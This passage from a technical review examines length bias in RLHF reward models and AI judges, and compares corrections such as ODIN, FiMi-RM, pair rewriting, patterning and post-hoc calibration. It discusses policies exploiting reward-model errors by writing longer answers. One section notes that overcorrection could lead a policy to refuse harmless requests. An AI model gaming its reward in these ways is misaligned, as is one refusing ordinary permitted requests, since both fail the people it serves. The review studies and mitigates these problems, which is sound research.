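These results come from small models from 2023, with outputs capped at a few hundred tokens and simulated annotators instead of people. Singhal and colleagues also tried reward models with 13 billion parameters, but these were only slightly more accurate. They did not test reward models whose developers had tried to remove length bias, as developers later did.

### How length gets into the preference data

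Some of the preference for length comes from annotators, who can reasonably prefer a longer summary because it contains more. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked labelers to judge each summary against its own length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labelers were to imagine that these were the two writers' budgets and say who had used theirs better. Under this instruction, length had no significant effect on judged quality. However, a reward model trained on these labels learns how well a summary uses its space and gets no information about how long it should be.

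Preference pairs can favor longer responses even when no annotator is involved. Among the settings Singhal and colleagues studied, the preference for length was strongest in RLCD, where a language model wrote the pairs under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful. A model told to be unhelpful presumably also tends to write less.

The third source is the AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses. Developers use such judges to label preference pairs and to evaluate trained policies. If the judges used for both tasks are biased towards length, the evaluation will count the resulting increase in length as an improvement.

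### Longer answers often contain more

Whether an AI judge's preference for long answers is a bias depends on what the extra words contain. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by its conditional entropy given the instruction. In GPT-4's answers, information mass rose with word count.

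In a test of this idea, GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval instructions under different prompts, then judged the results against its ordinary answers. Answers that repeated an ordinary answer three times, tripling its length without adding information, won less than half the time. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost, although their measured information was about the same as that of the ordinary answers. Extra length alone was therefore not enough to make an answer win. When the only added instruction was to give more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones and the concise answers lost to them.

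Human raters made the same comparisons, with very similar results:

| Answers compared with GPT-4's ordinary answers | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |

The gap between detailed and concise answers is 50 points for GPT-4 and 51 points for the human raters, so GPT-4 did not favour detail more than people did on this test. Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten widely used reward models, found that the scores fell from detailed to concise, and present this as length bias. But they also say that the detailed answers contain more information, and the human ratings follow the same order. The scores would show a bias only if the reward models favoured detail more than people do, or if the human raters overvalue it.

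AI judges sometimes overrate length. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of several hundred words over a much shorter one that human raters preferred. Extra words add little when a question needs only a brief verdict. Length is therefore partly informative even for a single judge, and how informative it is depends on the prompt.

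Hu and colleagues also measured how much of DPO's benefit survives when the length of the competing answer is closer to the policy's own. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five bands, each 200 words wide, and compared each response with a reference from its own band. For the TÜLU 2 models, DPO raised average length by about 80 words. The gains in win rate, in percentage points, were:

| Model size | Gain against ordinary reference answers | Gain against references from the same length band |
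|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remains, far more than remains at equal length in WebGPT or RLCD. The two measurements are hard to compare, because one concerns a judge's choices and the other a reward model's scores. The bands are also wide enough that a 390-word response can be compared with a 210-word reference, so some of the remaining gain may come from length. Because GPT-4 is both the judge and the writer of the reference answers, any quirk in its preferences affects both columns.

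### The reversed sign in newer reward models

By 2026, it was no longer accurate to say simply that reward models favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2023 OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa and four newer models that rank near the top of a standard leaderboard. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer and still be correct. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution from its attempts. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

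The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If the length of the correct solution has no effect on its score, its concise and verbose versions should outscore the incorrect one equally often.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
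| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. It scored the verbose correct solution above the concise wrong one in 84% of cases, apparently because the correct one was longer. Verbosity had the opposite effect in all four newer models. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the concise wrong solution above the correct one in 44% of cases when the correct solution was verbose, compared with 19% when it was concise.

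Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose responses. That is plausible, but they tested finished reward models and did not train matched ones with and without the curation. Some of the drop may also reflect quality, because a solution that a small language model has inflated to nearly three times its length may be tedious or muddled. A reward model should still score a muddled correct solution above a wrong one.

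The same five models look different when measured by correlation. The next table gives three correlations that Fein and colleagues report before applying their own correction. The pooled figures come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses on many subjects, and the within-prompt figures come from 64 sampled responses to each prompt.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
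|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |

Every measurement for DeBERTa has the same sign. For Skywork-Llama-8B, all three correlations are positive, yet lengthening a correct solution makes it more likely to score below a wrong one. Even the sign of a "known" bias can therefore depend on how one measures it. The pooled figures include differences between prompts. A reward model can also favour longer answers to open-ended instructions but penalise long solutions to arithmetic problems. The rewritten solutions are much longer than the originals, so they may test lengths that few sampled responses reach.

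The choice of measurement affects how a developer would correct a reward model. AllenAI-Llama-8B has a pooled correlation of +0.369 with length, but on problems like those in GSM8K it already penalizes length enough to score wrong solutions above correct ones. Correcting for the pooled correlation would increase that penalty.

### Why a correlation is not yet a bias

The correlation between reward and length does not establish whether a reward model is sound, even when it is zero, because the quality of answers can itself vary with length. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics data, the wrong solutions were on average slightly longer than the concise correct ones. A reward model that judged only correctness would show a slightly negative correlation across these solutions, even though it had no bias against length. Hu and colleagues' human raters strongly preferred detailed answers to concise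 ones, so a reward model that matched their judgement would show a positive correlation. Forcing the correlation to zero would make either reward model worse.

Comparing verbose correct solutions with wrong ones avoids this difficulty, because a wrong solution should score lower than a correct one however much length is worth. Most open-ended requests have no answer key. Whether Skywork-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation of +0.134 on AlpacaEval is too high, too low or about right depends on how the true quality of those responses varies with their length.

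## Trials of corrections built into reward-model training

A reward model learns to over-reward length from preference data, so one remedy is to change how it is trained. Researchers have given the model a separate output for length, fitted the effect of length as a curve, and rewritten or reweighted the preference pairs. Each method needs a rule for how much of the length effect to remove, and preference data alone do not provide one. Some trials test only whether the corrected reward model ranks held-out pairs better. Others also use it to train a policy, which is a stronger test because optimisation can expose errors that do not appear in a fixed set of pairs.

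### A separate output for length

Shen and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023 with a product of experts, which combines two models by multiplying their outputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model jointly with a 560-million-parameter one, giving the smaller model a higher learning rate and adding random noise to its inputs. They expected the smaller model to absorb crude patterns such as length, and discarded it after training. The correlation between reward and length fell only partly, for example from 0.39 to 0.30, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove length bias completely. In one PPO experiment, training against the corrected reward model produced outputs 15% shorter than training against an ordinary one, but still 14% longer than before training. Human annotators gave these outputs a 57% win rate over those from ordinary PPO.

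Nothing in that design tells the small model which pattern to absorb. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used the token count itself. ODIN's final layer has two sets of weights, called heads, which read the same internal state h:

quality score r_Q = W_Q · h, and length score r_L = W_L · h.

Training minimises a sum of three kinds of loss. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the two scores together:

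ranking loss = −log σ( r_Q(x, y₁) + r_L(x, y₁) − r_Q(x, y₂) − r_L(x, y₂) ),

where y₁ is the response that annotators preferred. If length helps to predict their choices, the length head can supply that information and the quality head doesn't have to. But the ranking loss depends only on the sum of the two scores, so it leaves open how the heads divide the work. The length loss settles this:

length loss = | ρ(r_Q, L) | − ρ(r_L, L).

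Here L is the number of tokens and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over a batch of responses. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score does not correlate with it at all. The last term encourages the heads to read different components of h:

orthogonality loss = | W_Q · W_L |.

One of the added losses is zero when the two sets of weights are perpendicular. A quality head with every weight at zero would satisfy both added losses without measuring anything, so the researchers normalised the weights. They counted all the loss terms equally.

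After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning. If one response leads another by 1.0 point and 0.7 of that comes from the length head, reinforcement learning uses only the remaining 0.3 points. Discarding the length head removes any credit that longer answers deserve, along with the undeserved part.

### Quality at each response length

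Chen and colleagues tested policies as well as reward models. Both started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The researchers trained the reward models on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and the policies on 7,494 prompts. They trained the policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares the reward for each sampled response with the reward for the response the policy produces by always choosing the most likely next token.

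GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's own, judging every pair in both orders. The researchers summarised the results as

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / (number of prompts).

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties scores 70. Because GPT-4 may itself favour length, the researchers trained many policies with different settings, plotted win score against average length, and compared the best score each method reached at each length, instead of comparing single policies. A method that only makes answers longer does not raise the best score at a given length.

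At every average length from 210 tokens upwards (Vicuna's own answers averaged 220), the best policy trained with ODIN scored higher than the best policy trained with an ordinary reward model, under both PPO and ReMax. The search for the best baseline policy was wider and included limits on the size of the reward and penalties for length. The best score from a set of runs rises by luck as the number of runs grows, so the wider search should have favoured the baselines. With only 300 prompts, each win score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the consistent ordering across lengths is more persuasive than any one comparison.

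The same search showed the effect of the training settings alone. A larger β kept responses short but also kept the policy close to Vicuna, so its win score fell. Limiting PPO's updates more tightly improved the curve by about 2.5 points. Limiting the size of the reward helped at some thresholds, though a very strict limit stopped the policy from learning. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for combining these settings.

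They also compared ODIN with a length penalty, reward − α × (number of tokens), under matched training settings. The penalty raised the curve for both algorithms, but less than ODIN did. For PPO they tried penalties from 0.005 to 0.1 points per 100 tokens, so the comparison does not cover stronger ones. Eight college students compared responses from policies with similar average response lengths, one trained with ODIN and the other with the length penalty. They preferred ODIN's responses at all three lengths tested, by a margin that grew with length. Because average lengths were similar, the raters' taste for long or short answers should have had little effect.

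After training, the policies stayed within a point of Vicuna's scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, ODIN's policies gained about two points and those trained with the ordinary reward model gained about one.

### What a zero correlation leaves behind

On held-out OpenAssistant pairs, the correlation between ODIN's quality score and length was −0.03. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the responses, fell from 0.42 for the ordinary reward model to about 0.01. Accuracy fell by less than a point, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Dividing the pairs by which response was longer gives a less complete picture of success:

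| Reward model | Accuracy when annotators preferred the longer response | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter | Share of pairs in which it picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the two accuracies and the share of pairs in which annotators preferred the longer response, which was 66%. ODIN picks the longer response more often than the annotators did. A reward model that was right 69% of the time, whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter response, would pick the longer one in only 56% of pairs.

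A score that has no correlation with length can still often favour the longer response, probably because ODIN's length loss removes a correlation pooled across prompts. The loss compares the preferred responses in a batch with one another, and does the same for the rejected ones, but most of these responses answer different prompts. The longer of two answers to the same prompt can therefore still score higher.

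A reward model could still have length bias even if reward and length had zero correlation within each prompt, because correlation measures only linear relationships. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the relationship between reward and length is nonlinear. In their ordinary reward model, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly.

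An invented example shows what a straight-line correction does to such a curve. Suppose the undeserved reward rises by 1 point over the first 100 tokens and then stays constant, and that responses are spread evenly between 0 and 200 tokens. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting it leaves this error:

| Length in tokens | Undeserved reward | Straight-line correction | Remaining error |
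|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The remaining error has zero correlation and zero rank correlation with length, but a policy can still gain half a point by writing responses of about 100 tokens. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they used ODIN to choose among sampled responses. It chose fewer very long responses than an ordinary reward model did, but the choices shifted mainly towards medium lengths rather than short ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues' 2025 condition, that scores should have the same distribution at every length, would rule out systematically higher scores at medium lengths.

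### Fitting the length curve

Zhao and colleagues' own method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the bias before removing it. It has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. They train a small network, the fitting model, to predict the reward from length alone. It receives the token count as 32 numbers, which lets it represent a curve. Its training maximises the correlation between its prediction and the actual reward.
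3. They resume training the reward model with two losses, the usual ranking loss and the size of the correlation between the reward and the fitting model's prediction. Every eight steps they switch between training the reward model and updating the fitting model, so that the curve keeps up with whatever bias remains.

In the example above, the fitting model would learn the bent line, and the penalty in the third stage would act on the bend as well as the overall slope. The losses use correlation only to measure agreement between two scores, so they don't force the relation with length to be linear.

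The researchers tested reward models and two uses of them, with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, two open language models. They trained each reward model on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. With Qwen, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs in which annotators preferred the longer response, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs in which they preferred the shorter. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 70.1% before and 69.8% after. The same calculation as for ODIN gives the share of pairs in which each reward model picks the longer response:

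| Reward model | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 69% |
| Fixed length penalty | 63% | 66% |
| ODIN | 63% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 57% | 54% |

The annotators preferred the longer response in 58% of these pairs. A reward model that agreed with them 70% of the time regardless of length would choose the longer response in 53%. Relative to that 53% baseline, FiMi-RM removed most of the excess preference for length and ODIN removed less than half of it.

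Zhao and colleagues tested the reward models under optimisation by using them to select the best of eight samples and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4 compared the results with answers from the starting model. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both sides' answers were equally long, followed by the average length in tokens (in brackets).

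| Reward model | Qwen, best of 8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, best of 8 | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% (148) | 58.6% (254) | 62.9% (179) | 57.4% (267) |
| Fixed length penalty | 69.2% (144) | 57.7% (227) | 62.7% (158) | 57.8% (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4% (115) | 58.9% (244) | 63.5% (168) | 58.0% (214) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% (125) | 62.2% (174) | 66.7% (123) | 59.5% (189) |

FiMi-RM scores highest in every column, 2 to 4 points above the ordinary reward model. It leads ODIN by 1.2 to 3.3 points, and on a benchmark of 805 prompts the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The fixed length penalty hardly helped. ODIN clearly beats the ordinary reward model in only one column. This is a weaker result than Chen and colleagues reported, but they used different data and a different optimisation method.

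The DPO policies also did slightly better with FiMi-RM on two other tests. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the Qwen policy averaged 4.8 with FiMi-RM and 4.4 with the ordinary reward model. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the figures were 19.0% and 17.4%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reason to prefer longer answers, and question whether the correct correlation between length and reward is exactly zero. A flexible curve can remove more undeserved reward than a straight line, but it can also remove more deserved reward.

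### Rewriting the preference pairs

Changing the training pairs might separate length from content directly. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the content, for instance by adding or deleting filler. Others changed the content but kept the length, such as by removing details or substituting wrong information.

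Kim and colleagues started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was noticeably longer, and generated about 945,000 rewritten comparisons. They then looked for pairs whose original ranking seemed to depend on length. Suppose a reference reward model scores a long response A above a shorter response B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to the length of B, giving A′. If the reward model scores B above A′, the ranking has flipped. A second kind of test lengthens B to match A. They classified a pair as length-biased if more than half of these tests flipped its ranking, which happened for 47% of pairs.

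From these pairs they built about 412,000 training examples of two kinds:

- B beats A′, where the two are about equally long and A′ keeps the content of A.
- A beats A″, where A″ is as long as A but has worse content.

Both responses in each example are about the same length, so a reward model cannot learn to predict the winner from length. The method still depends on each rewrite preserving the intended property. A classifier that checked for this rejected only about 1% of the rewrites, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient.

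The source of the labels is a more serious concern. Response A was preferred in the original data, but the new label favours B's content because a reward model ranked B higher once the lengths matched. If that reward model ranks content poorly, or if shortening A removed something useful, the new examples can train a model to prefer worse content.

The tests of the reward models do little to remove this concern. Kim and colleagues selected comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The ordinary reward model agreed with people in only 24.9% of them, which shows a strong preference for length. Full retraining on the new examples raised agreement to between 49% and 51%, about the same as a coin toss. On the pairs in the first version of RewardBench, all the reward models also averaged close to chance, between 48.6% and 50.6%. The corrected models had lost their preference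 for length, but these figures give little evidence that they could judge content.

The policies nevertheless improved. All of them started from a fine-tuned version of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and the judge compared their answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
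| PPO, ordinary reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO, ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| PPO, retrained on the new examples | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The ordinary win rate also rose, so length control alone does not explain the gain. Brevity does not explain it either, since ODIN's policy wrote even shorter answers and won far less often. The retrained reward model must have rewarded something else that the judge also favoured. It may have learned to penalise filler, which GPT-4o-mini had inserted into many of the rewrites. That would also explain why responses became 45% shorter, which there is no obvious reason to expect from a reward model that simply ignores length.

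The experiment shows that the new examples can produce a better policy with shorter responses. It doesn't show that they stop a policy from exploiting length, because PPO with the ordinary reward model had not lengthened responses. ODIN's poor result is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on a smaller model than the original, and Zhao and colleagues, who rebuilt it on larger ones, found that it helped a little. Neither group checked its policies for a shift towards other features, such as formatting.

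### Reweighting the existing pairs

Rewriting responses requires someone to specify length as the problem and a language model to change it without changing anything else. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead changed how much each pair of responses counts in training. They specified the bias through RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. It compares correct answers with wrong ones in every combination of styles and groups the results into three splits. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy split, both answers have the same style in the Normal split, and the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Hard split. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

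The method, called patterning, estimates how each training pair affects each split. The researchers train an ordinary reward model and then sample many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data. If the copies that do worse on a particular training pair also do worse on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on Hard. They call the measured effect a susceptibility:

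susceptibility = −Cov( loss on the split, loss on the pair − average loss over all pairs ).

A negative value means that more weight on the pair would lower the loss on the split. The researchers then choose a target, in this case a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, and calculate the smallest change in the weights that should produce it:

weight of a pair = 1 + α × (calculated change for that pair).

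The constant α sets the strength of the intervention. If a weight comes out negative, they swap the preferred and rejected responses and use the weight's absolute value. They then retrain the reward model from scratch. The calculation is exact only for small changes, and their changes were large, so they chose the target and α by trying several combinations.

They applied this to Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 preference pairs from Skywork, an open dataset, and repeated the training with five random seeds. They also tried weights based on length alone, scaled to match those from patterning. The length-only weights overcorrected, making the reward model more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more than the patterning weights did. The patterning weights favoured pairs in which the shorter response had won, but their correlation with the difference in word count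 was only −0.23. A pair's usefulness for removing the bias evidently depended in large part on something other than the length of its responses.

The next table shows accuracy in each part of RM-Bench before and after patterning.

| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
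| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Requests the model should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Sensitive requests it should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

Overall, accuracy rose 14.2 points on the Hard split and fell 14.0 on Easy. It fell slightly on Normal, where style cannot help or hurt. Patterning therefore changed which pairs the reward model gets wrong without making it better at judging content. Similarly, ODIN and FiMi-RM gained accuracy on pairs with a shorter winner and lost it on pairs with a longer one, with almost no change in total accuracy. This trade-off could still be worthwhile, because a policy in training can always write more and so repeatedly exploit errors that favour long responses. Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested only reward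 models, so their results do not show whether a policy would benefit.

The researchers also ran their main test on the benchmark they had used to define the target. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, but they had consulted that benchmark when choosing the target and α. Calculating the susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 hours of computation on current graphics processors. Reusing the weights for other models raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

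### Too much correction for some prompts

The overall figures average over very different results for different types of prompt. In chat, patterning worked as intended and made accuracy on Easy and Hard almost equal. In code it had no effect, and the gap of more than 40 points remained. On sensitive requests that deserve an answer, it overcorrected, and the reward model no longer reliably scored a correct, detailed answer above a short refusal. A policy trained on this reward model might learn to refuse harmless requests.

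Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced this failure to a small part of the training data. In 2,112 of the 74,508 pairs, annotators had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. These pairs teach a reward model that unnecessary refusals are bad, but they also look like evidence that longer answers are better. Patterning reduced their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them.

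When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop on the Easy split for such requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. Fewer than 3% of the pairs had therefore caused about two thirds of that drop. In those pairs length was partly informative, since the longer response had won for a good reason. The overall gain on Hard and the drop on RewardBench 2 were as large as before.

Using fifteen targets, one for each combination of prompt type and split, also reduced the damage. Easy accuracy on these requests fell by only 1.7 points. But the overall gain on Hard shrank to 10.2 points, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, and patterning reversed the labels of 18% of all training pairs instead of 5%. Chat improved much less, with Hard accuracy rising from 29.9% to 42.0%, and code still hardly changed.

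*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu and colleagues, 2025) addressed both kinds of failure. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method adds a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the weighting of the reward to suit it. In principle, this allows the method to reward length more when a prompt asks for a detailed explanation than when it asks a yes-or-no question. However, ordinary preference data do not show how much length each prompt calls for, so the component has to learn this from another source.

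## Trials of corrections applied after the reward model is trained

Retraining a reward model takes time, computation and preference data, and developers do not always publish the data. Several corrections start from a finished reward model and change only the scores it gives. Another adds the correction to the policy's training with DPO. They differ mainly in how they decide how much of the length effect to remove.

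### A fixed charge for length

The simplest correction is the length penalty that Chen and colleagues compared with ODIN. It subtracts α times the response's length from its score, where α is chosen by the developer. Huang and colleagues tested the penalty with α = 0.001, which subtracts 1 point per 1,000 characters. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested the same value in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Both teams took it from earlier work by Dong and colleagues and did not fit it to the reward models they were correcting.

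One constant cannot suit every reward model, because their scores span very different ranges. In Fein and colleagues' measurements on RewardBench 2, preferred responses outscored rejected ones by an average of 2.8 points with AllenAI-Llama-8B and 10.7 points with Skywork-Qwen-8B. A penalty of 1 point per 1,000 extra characters would cancel more than a third of the average gap in the first model and less than a tenth in the second. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank language models, the penalty had no effect with one reward model and made another's ranking worse. The right constant also depends on the responses. About 60% of the pairs in RewardBench differ in length by less than 600 characters, but fewer than 40% of those in AlpacaEval do, so the same constant changes more of the AlpacaEval rankings.

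If α is larger than the undeserved reward for length, the corrected score undervalues longer answers. If α is larger than the whole slope of reward on length, optimisation makes responses shorter. Shinoda and colleagues' results show how easily this happens. They had two reward models, FsfairX and the 2-billion-parameter GRM, pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the best response was longer than the worst in 63% of pairs for FsfairX and 55% for GRM. With the penalty, the shares fell to 41% and 26%. Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 1,968 characters before training and 1,571 after DPO on GRM's penalised choices.

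### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration replaces the chosen constant with a curve estimated from the reward model's own scores. It uses locally weighted regression, known as LOESS or LOWESS:

1. Score a large collection of responses and record each one's length.
2. For each response, take the part of the collection closest to it in length, for example the nearest third. Fit a straight line of reward on length to these neighbours, giving more weight to the closest ones.
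3. Read off the line's value at the response's own length. This is the estimated average reward for a response that long.
4. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to responses whose scores lie far from the curve.
5. Subtract the final estimate from each response's score.

Suppose responses of 2,000 characters average 2.5 points and responses of 800 characters average 1.5. Before calibration, a 2,000-character response that scores 3.0 ranks above an 800-character response that scores 2.2. Calibration subtracts the average for each length, which leaves scores of 0.5 and 0.7, so the shorter response ranks higher.

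The method needs no human labels and no access to the reward model's internals. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored responses were enough to improve accuracy on RewardBench. The curve can have any shape as long as it changes slowly with length. The method treats the entire curve as bias, so it depends on the assumption that quality does not vary systematically with length.

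Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail for particular kinds of prompt, so they let the user subtract only a fraction γ of the curve. In the earlier straight-line example, where each 100 tokens added 1.0 undeserved point and 0.3 deserved points, the right fraction would be 1.0/1.3, or about 0.77. But to choose it, the user has to know how much reward longer answers deserve.

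### Results of calibration

On the first version of RewardBench, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of about 2.9 points. Applying the length penalty before calibrating raised it by 3.1 points. Calibration alone lowered the accuracy of five models, by at most about one point. It reduced the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, whereas the penalty alone reduced it to 0.21.

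The gain in accuracy overstates the improvement, because RewardBench favours short answers. Huang and colleagues report that always picking the shorter response is correct 60% of the time on the whole benchmark and 90% on its hardest chat questions. A correction can therefore raise accuracy by creating a preference for short answers. The best average result came at γ = 1.4, which removes considerably more than the estimated bias.

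Shinoda and colleagues' tests of the same method on FsfairX support this reading. Calibration raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 90.1%. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the Hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the Easy split. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Calibration turned a strong preference for elaborate answers into a strong preference for plain ones, probably because the curve pools responses to all prompts, and the pooled slope can be steeper than the slope among answers to one prompt. With GRM, accuracies on the two splits were nearly equal after calibration, at 67.0% and 69.5%.

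Huang and colleagues also used eight reward models to rank 184 language models. To see how easily a language model could raise its win rate by changing the length of its answers, they asked five models for ordinary, concise and detailed answers and measured how much the win rates varied. The variation was 12% to 38% with the length penalty and 9% to 12% with calibration. Less variation is not always better, since detailed answers often contain more information, but calibration also generally brought the rankings closer to those from human votes.

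The most demanding test used reward-model scores to train policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses from the policy, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table compares policies trained on the original and the calibrated scores. The GRM here has 8 billion parameters, more than the one Shinoda and colleagues used.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
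|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% → 51.4% | 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% → 50.5% | 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% → 69.5% | 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% → 70.5% | 2,106 → 1,780 |

These gains of 7 to 10 points are large, but Shinoda and colleagues found smaller gains, of about 5 points each, when they repeated the two FsfairX experiments with somewhat different training settings. Calibration also reduced the drop that DPO caused in the policies' average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

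The same method can remove the effect of other measurable features. When Huang and colleagues calibrated for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.9 points on average. Calibrating for formatting and length together raised it by 2.6 points, less than calibrating for length alone. They suggest this is because length and formatting are correlated, which their method does not account for.

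### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues remove a length direction from the reward model's last internal state h. To find it, they used the concise and verbose mathematics solutions described earlier. The length direction is the difference between two averages, rescaled to have length 1:

p = (average h of verbose correct solutions − average h of concise correct solutions) / (size of that difference).

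The correction then projects each new state onto the space perpendicular to p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

If the final layer is linear with weights w, the score changes from w · h to w · h − (w · p)(p · h). The correction therefore subtracts a multiple of p · h, the network's representation of verbosity. The reward model's weights determine the size and sign of that multiple, w · p, so nobody has to choose it. A reward model that penalises verbosity gets the opposite correction from one that rewards it.

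The next table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the verbose correct solution and the concise correct solution outscored a wrong one. Zero means that lengthening the solution made no difference.

| Reward model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
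| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

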